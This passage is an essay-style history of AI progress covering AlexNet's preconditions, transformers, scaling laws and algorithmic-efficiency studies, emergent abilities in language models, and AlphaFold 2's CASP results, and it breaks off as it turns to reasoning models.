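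The San Diego group had rediscovered back-propagation. Paul Werbos had described it in a 1974 thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1976 as a way to analyse rounding errors. LeCun published his own version in 1985. With so many independent discoveries, somebody would very probably have found the method without the San Diego group. The group's contribution was to persuade people that it was worth using in neural networks.

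George Miller, a psychologist at Princeton, started WordNet in 1985 as a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, so that "husky" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Li wanted pictures for every noun in English and used WordNet as a ready-made list, although its makers had not designed it for computer vision. The photographs came from the web, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, labelled them.

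The chips came from the video-game industry. Drawing a three-dimensional scene requires doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and so does training a neural network. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which made it much easier to program its chips for purposes other than graphics. Krizhevsky used two ordinary gaming cards and wrote the code for them himself.

### Whether the result could have come sooner

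Slow computers, rather than a failure of communication, explain most of the 53-year delay. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that a desktop processor from 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from 1991, and that a graphics chip added a further factor of 50 to 100. By those figures, training AlexNet would have taken between one and three years on a single ordinary processor in 2011, and at least 80,000 years on one from 1991. A supercomputer could have narrowed that gap but not closed it. Nobody in 1991 had a million labelled photographs either.

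The timing also suggests that AlexNet did not depend on one lucky meeting between fields. Several groups put convolutional networks on graphics chips between 2006 and 2011, soon after the chips became usable for this. Hinton and his students also blame the disappointments of the 1980s on a shortage of data and computation, and they call Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". They had an interest in saying that their ideas had been right, but the arithmetic supports their explanation.

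Better exchange might have produced a network like AlexNet a few years earlier. CUDA was available from 2007 and ImageNet from 2009, so a team could have entered such a network in the first ImageNet contest, two years before AlexNet. It would have lacked dropout and possibly the rule that turns negative sums into zero, which Hinton and a student introduced in 2010 and which made training several times faster. The main barrier in those years was between AI researchers who worked on vision and those who worked on neural networks, not between AI and another discipline.

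Li might also have found more support for starting ImageNet earlier. She began it against conventional wisdom, and the people best placed to build such a dataset had little reason to want one while their own methods gained less from extra data than neural networks would.

Graphics chips are the outside contribution most likely to have changed the date of AlexNet. At the rate Cireşan's group in Lugano gives for ordinary processors, a 50- to 100-fold gain in speed took seven or eight years. At that rate, without the game industry, cheap hardware would have reached the necessary speed around 2020. A rich laboratory might have reached it sooner by linking many ordinary processors, although the Lugano group found that slow communication between processors made this impractical for their networks.

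## Language models from 2017 to 2023

AlexNet combined an old idea with new chips and a large dataset, and language models later did the same on a far larger scale. The causes of language models' progress are easier to separate, because researchers have trained old and new designs side by side and measured how much compute each needs to reach the same error. From this they can estimate how much of the progress came from one idea, how much from many small refinements and how much from using more compute.

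### From the LSTM to the transformer

A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the training examples. If the model gave the actual next token a probability $p$, its loss, or error, on that token is $-\ln p$. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of about 0.69, and 5 per cent gives a loss of about 3. An average loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens.

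AI researchers borrowed this way of scoring predictions from information theory. Claude Shannon, who founded that field, estimated in 1951 how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text.

Before 2017 the best language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Its memory is a list of numbers, and at each token the network updates every number $c$ by the rule

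$$c_{\text{new}} = f\,c_{\text{old}} + i\,g$$

Here $g$ is new information from the current token, and $f$ and $i$ are "gates" between 0 and 1 that control how much of the stored memory to keep and how much of $g$ to add. If $f$ is 0.9 at every step, only 12 per cent of a stored number remains after 20 tokens. An LSTM can learn to keep $f$ close to 1, but it must still fit everything it may need later into a memory of fixed size. It must also finish one token before starting the next, so it can't make full use of a graphics chip, which can do thousands of calculations at once.

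In 2017 a team mostly from Google published the transformer, which they had designed for translation. It has no running memory. Instead, each token can draw directly on every earlier token through an operation called attention. The network calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token $j$ to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

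$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The number $d$ is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the old cabinet", and the scores for "keys", "cabinet" and "old" are 4, 2 and 0. Ignoring the other words, the weights are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. The output is then mostly information from "keys", which helps the model predict "are" rather than "is". The model can use a word 400 tokens back as easily as the previous one.

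A transformer has many layers, each of which performs many such operations. During training the whole text is already known, so the network can predict every token in a passage at the same time, which suits graphics chips well.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, its data and its training compute grow. A DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann revised the result in 2022 and fitted this formula:

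$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from limited model size, and the third is the added loss from limited data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text.

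The two teams disagreed about the best balance between model size and amount of text. With a hundred times as much compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 29 times as large and used 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team would have increased both about tenfold. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and took about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, enough for about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. A model a quarter of that size, trained on four times as much text with the same compute, would have a loss of 1.94. Though the difference in loss is small, an ideally balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute. DeepMind built a model of roughly this smaller size, called Chinchilla, and researchers have since used its name for this way of dividing compute.

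Several people behind the 2020 result had trained as physicists. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and his co-authors Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei had doctorates in physics or biophysics. Physicists often look for simple laws that relate a few large-scale quantities regardless of the underlying details, and scaling laws are of this kind. A few months later, all three men co-wrote OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a much larger model.

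It is less clear that AI needed physicists for this. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already reported in 2017 that deep learning improves predictably with scale. The OpenAI team's advice on how to balance model size and training data was also wrong, partly because they had based it on small models and left some parameters out of the count. The physicists seem to have contributed the confidence to treat a fitted curve as a law and spend money on it, but this is an untested interpretation.

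### A few large advances or many small ones

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the effects of better methods from those of greater spending. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute-equivalent gain between 2014 and 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, though they called this calculation naive and saw no gain that large in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more.

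Their formula assumes efficiency improves by a constant percentage each year, and by the same factor for small and large models. It therefore can't show whether the 22,000-fold gain came from thousands of small improvements or a few big ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out.

The researchers began with ablations, in which you remove one component from a system, or replace it with an older one, and measure how much worse the system gets. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

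| Modern component | Replaces | Gain from this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of calculations | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| An optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Marking word order by rotating the lists of numbers | Adding a fixed wave pattern | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | An older one (GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
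| A different schedule for shrinking the steps | Earlier schedules | under 1.05-fold |

No single change in the table doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues undid four post-2017 improvements at once. They expected a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency based on the separate results, but found a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to a Model T engine, which may run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

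Small refinements on this scale cannot add up to 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore asked whether some gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and old-style transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each kind. With the irreducible part of the loss set at 1.9, the removable part was

$$\text{transformer: } 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad\qquad \text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

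The transformer's loss falls faster as compute $C$ grows. The old-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which a transformer reduces the compute an LSTM would need:

$$f(C) \approx \frac{C^{0.28}}{4200}$$

The exponent is $1 - 0.067/0.093$, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

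| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 7-fold |
| $10^{18}$ | 26-fold |
| $10^{20}$ | 95-fold |
| $10^{22}$ | 340-fold |

The change from Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's also helps more at larger scales. According to the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, it saves hardly any compute at $10^{20}$ operations but reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, their estimate for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they reconstruct the total gain since the LSTM as follows.

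| Source | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Gains from different sources multiply, so their shares make sense only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain. Progress in methods was therefore much lumpier than Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights suggests.

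### How one idea can look like steady progress

Suppose a laboratory switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and never improved its methods again, but increased its compute tenfold every two years. Compared with an LSTM, its methods would seem to become nearly twice as efficient every two years, though they would show no improvement over the 2017 transformer. The regular growth would come from the laboratory's budget, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute.

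Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of their network for each token. As training compute rises along its historical trend, these models appear to gain about 63 per cent a year in efficiency over LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero. A smooth curve of algorithmic progress is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ideas came gradually.

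How large a jump the transformer was depends on whether the trend it is measured against includes big ideas like the transformer itself. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at about sevenfold, with a range from 3 to 46, which they equate to nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, or about four years at the average rate Ho's team found. Neither reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, but that average rate already includes the transformer. If the remaining 2.6-fold gain over eleven years represents ordinary progress in methods, a 77-fold gain equals about fifty years of progress. This figure is shaky, because most of the refinements behind the 2.6-fold gain came after 2017 and the experiments did not measure progress before the LSTM.

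Scale also affects who benefits. At $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade or so of better methods brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than chips would have improved in ten years under Moore's law. A university group training small models would have seen modest progress in methods while the largest companies saw enormous progress.

### Limits of the reconstruction

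The experiments were tiny, and Gundlach and colleagues ran the final versions in three days on eight graphics chips. The ablations used a loss threshold of 5.3, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss equivalent to a choice among about seven. The LSTM runs reached about $10^{17}$ operations, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the curve roughly five powers of ten beyond the data. Google's PaLM had already used about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 2022, nearly 200 times more than the typical model in the reconstruction.

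Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain over such a distance. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still match the results at $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to about 35,900-fold. A cruder version of this check gives a range from 17-fold to over two million-fold. The two large changes account for most of the gain in every version, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

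That figure is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in the slopes or many smaller inventions could explain the gap. They may also have underestimated the LSTM, since few researchers have worked out how best to scale one up. Their short passages of 128 tokens probably understated the transformer's advantage, because transformers are especially good with long texts. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, so the 3.7-fold gain may be overstated.

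Most of the replies from 2026 accept that gains grow with scale but dispute how much this explains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, calls the extrapolation heroic. It also concedes that nearly all earlier estimates, including his own, were misleading because they ignored the effect of scale on gains. He gives better data at least as much weight, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than a design whose advantage depends on scale.

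Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by combining seven model-building recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same period. They trained the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. The oldest recipe was already a transformer, so the small gain from recipes agrees with Gundlach's ablations. Gundlach's team could not have seen the large gain from text because they trained every model on the same dataset.

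Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help small models most, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also note that many design improvements save no compute at a given size but prevent very large training runs from failing. If data did contribute as much as they found, progress since 2019 was more gradual than the 88 per cent suggests, because it came from a succession of better-filtered collections of text.

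Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect of scale. They counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found gains that grow with compute, reaching sevenfold at $10^{22}$ operations in one study and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ in the other. Forethought also argues that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, so if nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, somebody would probably have noticed it soon afterwards. Growing compute would then make large ideas harder to miss. But Gundlach and colleagues stress that such an idea may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so people without much compute may discard it.

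The late correction of Kaplan's advice fits both accounts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by a self-described non-expert, suggests that the mistake survived until 2022 because it did little harm in smaller models and was expensive to detect. Researchers found it fairly soon once it mattered. The post's guess is that, apart from the transformer and this correction, improvements to the core learning method have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

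Its author takes this as support for a view he loosely associates with Christiano, that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. Unlike Christiano, he expects this to make the arrival of general AI sudden. If a quite different approach replaces language models, its developers might also need little time to make it efficient. He admits that one case is weak evidence for such a forecast.

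### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but people care about what it can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which performance did not improve smoothly with scale. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. They adapted the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and compared the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

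On arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several powers of ten, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google's LaMDA improved only at about $10^{23}$, so the threshold differs between models. On a benchmark of 57 school and professional subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

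Even experts misjudged the effect of scaling up language models. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM, which had the same general design but used more compute, later passed the test.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their argument that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". The same all-or-nothing effect makes steady gains look like a jump on fifty-step tasks. On ten-step problems with independent errors, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ solves a share $p^{10}$ of them.

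| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A small test makes gradual progress look more sudden. A model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent has an 82 per cent chance of solving none of 200 problems, and it then gets the same score as a model that cannot solve any. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with scores that change continuously, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

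*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the mechanism more generally. If a hidden score $Z$ rises smoothly with scale and a benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the benchmark measures

$$A = P(Z > \tau)$$

This can change abruptly even though $Z$ does not. For instance, if nearly all of a model's scores lie within a narrow band, a small increase in scale may move the whole band across the threshold.

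Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores were close to chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because they had also seen sudden gains on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long chain of correct steps.

Later work supports claims of emergent abilities on some tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability they gave to the right option and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. A model that gives 25 per cent to each of four options has a Brier score of $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. Both measures are continuous, yet they stayed near the level of guessing until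 the model's training loss fell below a certain point, and then improved.

Chance in training is another source of jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting parameters and the order of their training data. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. If 10 per cent of small models, 50 per cent of medium ones and 90 per cent of large ones learn a skill, the average rises smoothly with size, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that trains one model of each size would therefore see a sudden jump at the first size where its model happened to learn the skill.

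Some tasks may also require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, however its answers are scored. The problem was built to have this property, so it proves that real thresholds can exist but doesn't show much about how common they are in ordinary language. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words one small model produced, changed abruptly at the same point in its training. Those changes happened during a single training run, which is different from a jump between a smaller model and a larger one.

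*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported sudden changes in behaviour, but not all. Researchers still can't say which of them reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

A jump in scores can matter for forecasting even if it is purely an artifact of the measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care most about the all-or-nothing score, since a program with one wrong line may be useless. The paper also suggests that researchers may see an ability appear first and then pick the smooth measure that would have predicted it.

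An ability that appears suddenly as models are scaled up can still develop gradually over time. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If an ability goes from useless to reliable over that increase, and developers release several models of intermediate scale along the way, outsiders have more than a year to notice it improving. If a developer goes straight to a model trained with ten times the compute, outsiders see the whole change in one release.

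## AlphaFold 2 and structural biology

Biologists who predict protein shapes have used the same contest since 1994, whereas developers of language models replace their benchmarks every few years, so few of their trends run for long. The contest's judges score every entry against shapes not yet published. In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did so well that the organisers declared the problem solved for single proteins. Machine-learning researchers built AlphaFold 2 with people trained in chemistry and biology, which makes it the fullest example of collaboration across disciplines inside an AI project.

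### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. By the early 1970s, Christian Anfinsen had shown that the sequence of amino acids determines this shape, so a computer could in principle predict the shape from the sequence.

A protein's sequence is easy to read, but finding its shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, takes a lot of work. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021), biologists had deposited about 180,000 structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, by 2021. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the number of known sequences, down from 2 per cent in 2004.

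The contest, called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), takes place every two years. Laboratories that have just solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence before the structure is public. Teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and assessors compare these with the experimental result without knowing which team made them. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a review of the program's design, notes that most targets are harder to predict than the average recent structure in the archive.

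The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. For each amino acid, the assessors measure how far the predicted position is from the real one. They then average the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If 60 per cent are within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 95 within 4 and all within 8, the score is about 84. Random predictions score 20 to 30, and a score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. A prediction that scores about 90 differs from the experimental structure by no more than experimental error would explain.

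Teams can often start from the known shape of a related protein and adjust it. The hardest targets have no recognisable relative in the archive, so they are the best test of whether a program can predict a new shape.

### A jump of one year or twelve

The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who was developing his own method, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that scores on hard targets were roughly flat for about ten years before 2012. Then they began to rise. CASP reports that the best models of the hardest targets averaged 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered and won that category with the first AlphaFold. In 2020 the trend line for the best models ended at about 85 for the most difficult targets. Because that figure is the end of a fitted line and not an average, any calculation from it is rough.

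The rate before 2018 has to be inferred. AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, estimated that progress in 2018 was about twice as fast as between 2012 and 2016. The gain of 12.8 points in two years then implies about 3.2 points a year for the earlier period. (He followed the best single group, while CASP's averages take the best model from any group, so the two don't match exactly.)

| Baseline | Points a year | Expected in 2020 | Jump, straight line | Jump, logarithm of the shortfall |
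|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 3.2 | 72 | 4 years | 12 years |
| 2016–2018 | 6.4 | 79 | 1 year | 3 years |

The last column applies the logarithmic scale used for AlexNet to the distance from a perfect score, which fell from 34.3 points to 15. Only one of the four figures is large enough to count as a substantial discontinuity. The average rate from 2002 to 2016, including the flat decade, is 0.9 points a year, which gives a straight-line jump of 19 years.

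The faster baseline covers a single interval, and DeepMind produced part of the gain in it, but other groups also improved in 2018. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found a similar though weaker rise when they averaged the six best groups on each target. The field had therefore already sped up, and a jump of a few years, about the size of AlexNet's, seems the most reasonable reading.

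People in the field felt a much larger jump. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, quoted by DeepMind (2020), thought the result had come decades before many of his colleagues would have predicted. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalls that he had expected most targets to score above 90 only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, about eight years ahead of his forecast. He thought it made AlexNet look incremental.

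AlphaFold 2's accuracy explains some of this surprise, because a biologist can do much more with a structure as good as an experimental one than with a roughly correct fold. By Pearce and Zhang's count, AlphaFold 2 reached experimental quality for about 35 per cent of the proteins without a useful relative in the archive, compared with an average of zero over the previous three contests. Counting only the structures that reach a threshold exaggerates suddenness, as all-or-nothing scores do for language models.

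### What related sequences reveal

Proteins in different species often descend from one ancestral protein and keep nearly the same shape while their sequences drift apart. Suppose amino acids 20 and 75 touch in the folded chain, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses the first charge would weaken the protein unless a second mutation reversed the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related sequences. Biologists can use these correlated mutations to infer which parts of the chain are in contact.

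Indirect correlations complicate this. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, even if they are far apart. In the simplest case the cure is to calculate the correlation that remains between A and C once B is taken into account:

$$r_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

If the correlation is 0.8 between positions A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C, then the correlation between A and C is zero after controlling for B, so B fully accounts for the link between them. Methods used in practice do this calculation for all pairs of positions at once. Many groups used the Potts model, which physicists had developed to describe magnetic materials.

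The idea of predicting contacts from sequences dates from 1994, but for years only about 20 per cent of the most confident predictions were right. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, stress that the methods did not improve between 2000 and 2014, although the amount of sequence data grew enormously. Progress required both more data and a way to remove indirect correlations. AlQuraishi points out that researchers had published the foundations of such a method in 1999 but could test it only in simulation, because they lacked large enough families of sequences. In 2016 the precision of the best group reached 47 per cent.

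Machine learning raised it to 70 per cent in 2018. A table of which positions touch looks like a black-and-white picture, so researchers could apply the convolutional networks that had succeeded on photographs. Jinbo Xu's group was the first to do this with real success, and later predicted the distance between two positions, giving a probability for each range of distances.

The first AlphaFold borrowed that step. Its network gave each possible distance $d$ between positions $i$ and $j$ a probability $p_{ij}(d)$. The program then looked for the shape with the lowest value of

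$$V = -\sum_{i<j} \ln \frac{p_{ij}(d_{ij})}{q_{ij}(d_{ij})}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is a reference probability, which corrects for distances that are common in all proteins. Without $q$, each pair adds $-\ln p$ to the total, so improbable distances raise the total most. Each token adds to a language model's loss in the same way. The program started with a rough shape and shifted it step by step to lower $V$, much as training lowers a network's error. The DeepMind team also added some conventional energy terms from physics.

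### How AlphaFold 2 works

Predicted distances can contradict one another. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be 20 from C, but a network that predicts each distance separately may predict all three. The first AlphaFold left such conflicts to be resolved in a later step that searched for the protein's shape, whereas AlphaFold 2 produces the shape inside the network.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. If it finds related proteins with known structures, it uses those too. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions. Many layers of attention, the transformer's central operation, update the two tables and pass information between them. Evidence that two positions mutate together changes their entry in the second table, and that entry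 affects how the next layer processes the sequences.

Another part of the network, which has some facts about chemical bonds built in, turns the tables into coordinates for every atom. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a guide to the design, explains that the program then feeds the result back to the start and repeats the process to refine it. Because the whole route from sequences to coordinates is one network, back-propagation can adjust all of it to reduce the error in the final shape. The network also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, and these estimates proved accurate.

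Attention and training by back-propagation came from machine learning. Biology supplied the problem, the method of scoring predictions, the use of correlated mutations and the archive of structures the network learned from. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, gives similar weight to decades of experimental work and to the statistical methods that biologists had slowly developed.

Weaker versions of the central idea also existed. In 2018, AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues each built a single trainable network that predicted a protein's shape from its sequence. Both networks used little or no information about related sequences, and neither could compete with the best methods of the time.

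### The team

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the method, has 34 authors. John Jumper, who led the work, had written his doctoral thesis on machine learning for simulations of protein folding. His co-authors included David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and Olaf Ronneberger, who had designed a widely used neural network for medical images. Another co-author, Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, develops software that searches for related sequences.

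AlQuraishi attributes the result first to the particular people on the team and then to how DeepMind organised them. They had few administrative duties and stayed in the same jobs for years, while university laboratories constantly lose students and junior researchers. They also shared the credit, and 18 of them were joint first authors of their contest abstract. University scientists usually need a record of individual work to get their next job, which makes this kind of coordination difficult.

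Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organised the contest, thought that the other teams together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but had split them among many competing groups. They blamed funding, especially in the United States, for encouraging small projects.

None of this isolates the effect of mixing disciplines. Other groups had borrowed deep learning for several years without collaborating with a leading AI laboratory, and AlQuraishi judged that the second-best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be in 2022. DeepMind's extra lead could have come from combining expertise, from its size, from its stable jobs or from its skill in machine learning alone. For the technical work, AlQuraishi leans towards skill in machine learning, because he thinks the hard problems had by then become machine-learning problems and the team needed only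 some knowledge of biology.

### How long the lead lasted

After the 2018 contest, DeepMind took many months to publish the full details of the first AlphaFold and did not release the code. By 2020, other groups had clearly overtaken that version, and programs anyone could use online had roughly matched it.

DeepMind revealed less about AlphaFold 2 at first. AlQuraishi complained that its talk at the 2020 conference contained ideas but almost no detail. Even so, David Baker's group at the University of Washington worked from related ideas and built RoseTTAFold, a network that processes the sequence, the distances and the coordinates side by side. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* that its accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. Their paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's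 and seven and a half months after the contest results.

DeepMind released its code as well. A week later, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), which had co-authors from the European Bioinformatics Institute, presented predictions for nearly all human proteins. Experimentally determined structures had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in those proteins. According to Nature's *After AlphaFold*, most of the successful entries in the 2022 contest incorporated AlphaFold.

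This is the quick spread between teams that Hanson expected, but conditions for copying were unusually good. Baker's group had worked on proteins for decades and had come second in 2020. It could train on the same public archive, and it knew roughly which ideas worked from DeepMind's talk. Everyone also knew from the contest that a solution existed, which a company working in secret could have hidden. A team can also keep a lead for years if it makes its next advance before the last one has spread. Rivals caught up with DeepMind's 2018 program, but DeepMind won the next contest with a new one.

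### A favourable problem

Protein structure prediction suited machine learning exceptionally well because it had a precise question, an agreed score, a large public archive of answers and a contest every two years. AlQuraishi argues that most of biology is different because the interesting work lies in deciding what to ask, and he considered DeepMind's approach excellent for answering questions but not for finding them. General AI would need to handle many tasks for which nobody has an agreed score or 180,000 worked examples. AlphaFold 2 is therefore good evidence that a concentrated effort can outpace other groups on a well-defined problem, but weak evidence about how general AI will arrive.

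Even within biology, the 2020 result covered less than the phrase "protein folding" suggests. AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shape of a single protein chain, but not how the chain folds. It could also miss changes that occur when proteins bind to one another. In 2020, programs for predicting the structures of bound proteins had made little progress since the previous CASP contest. Two years later, after groups had extended the new methods to these complexes, CASP found that accuracy at the points of contact had almost doubled.

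AlphaFold's descendants still dominated the most recent assessment, which Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. In the early contests, the question was whether predictions were useful at all. The organisers now mostly ask how close the field is to not needing experiments. It hasn't reached that point in drug design yet. *Using generative AI to transform peptide hits into small molecule leads*, a review from April 2026, describes many successors, including AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules. But it says that structures based on experimental data remain the gold standard as a starting point for drug design.

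## Reasoning models and faster progress since 2024

AlphaFold 2 learned from a problem whose answers could be scored precisely. Problems in mathematics and programming can be scored precisely too, because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run a program to see whether it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first language models trained on large numbers of such problems to reason at length before answering. Other companies soon released reasoning models too, and AI systems have since improved faster than before on most measures that go back far enough to compare.

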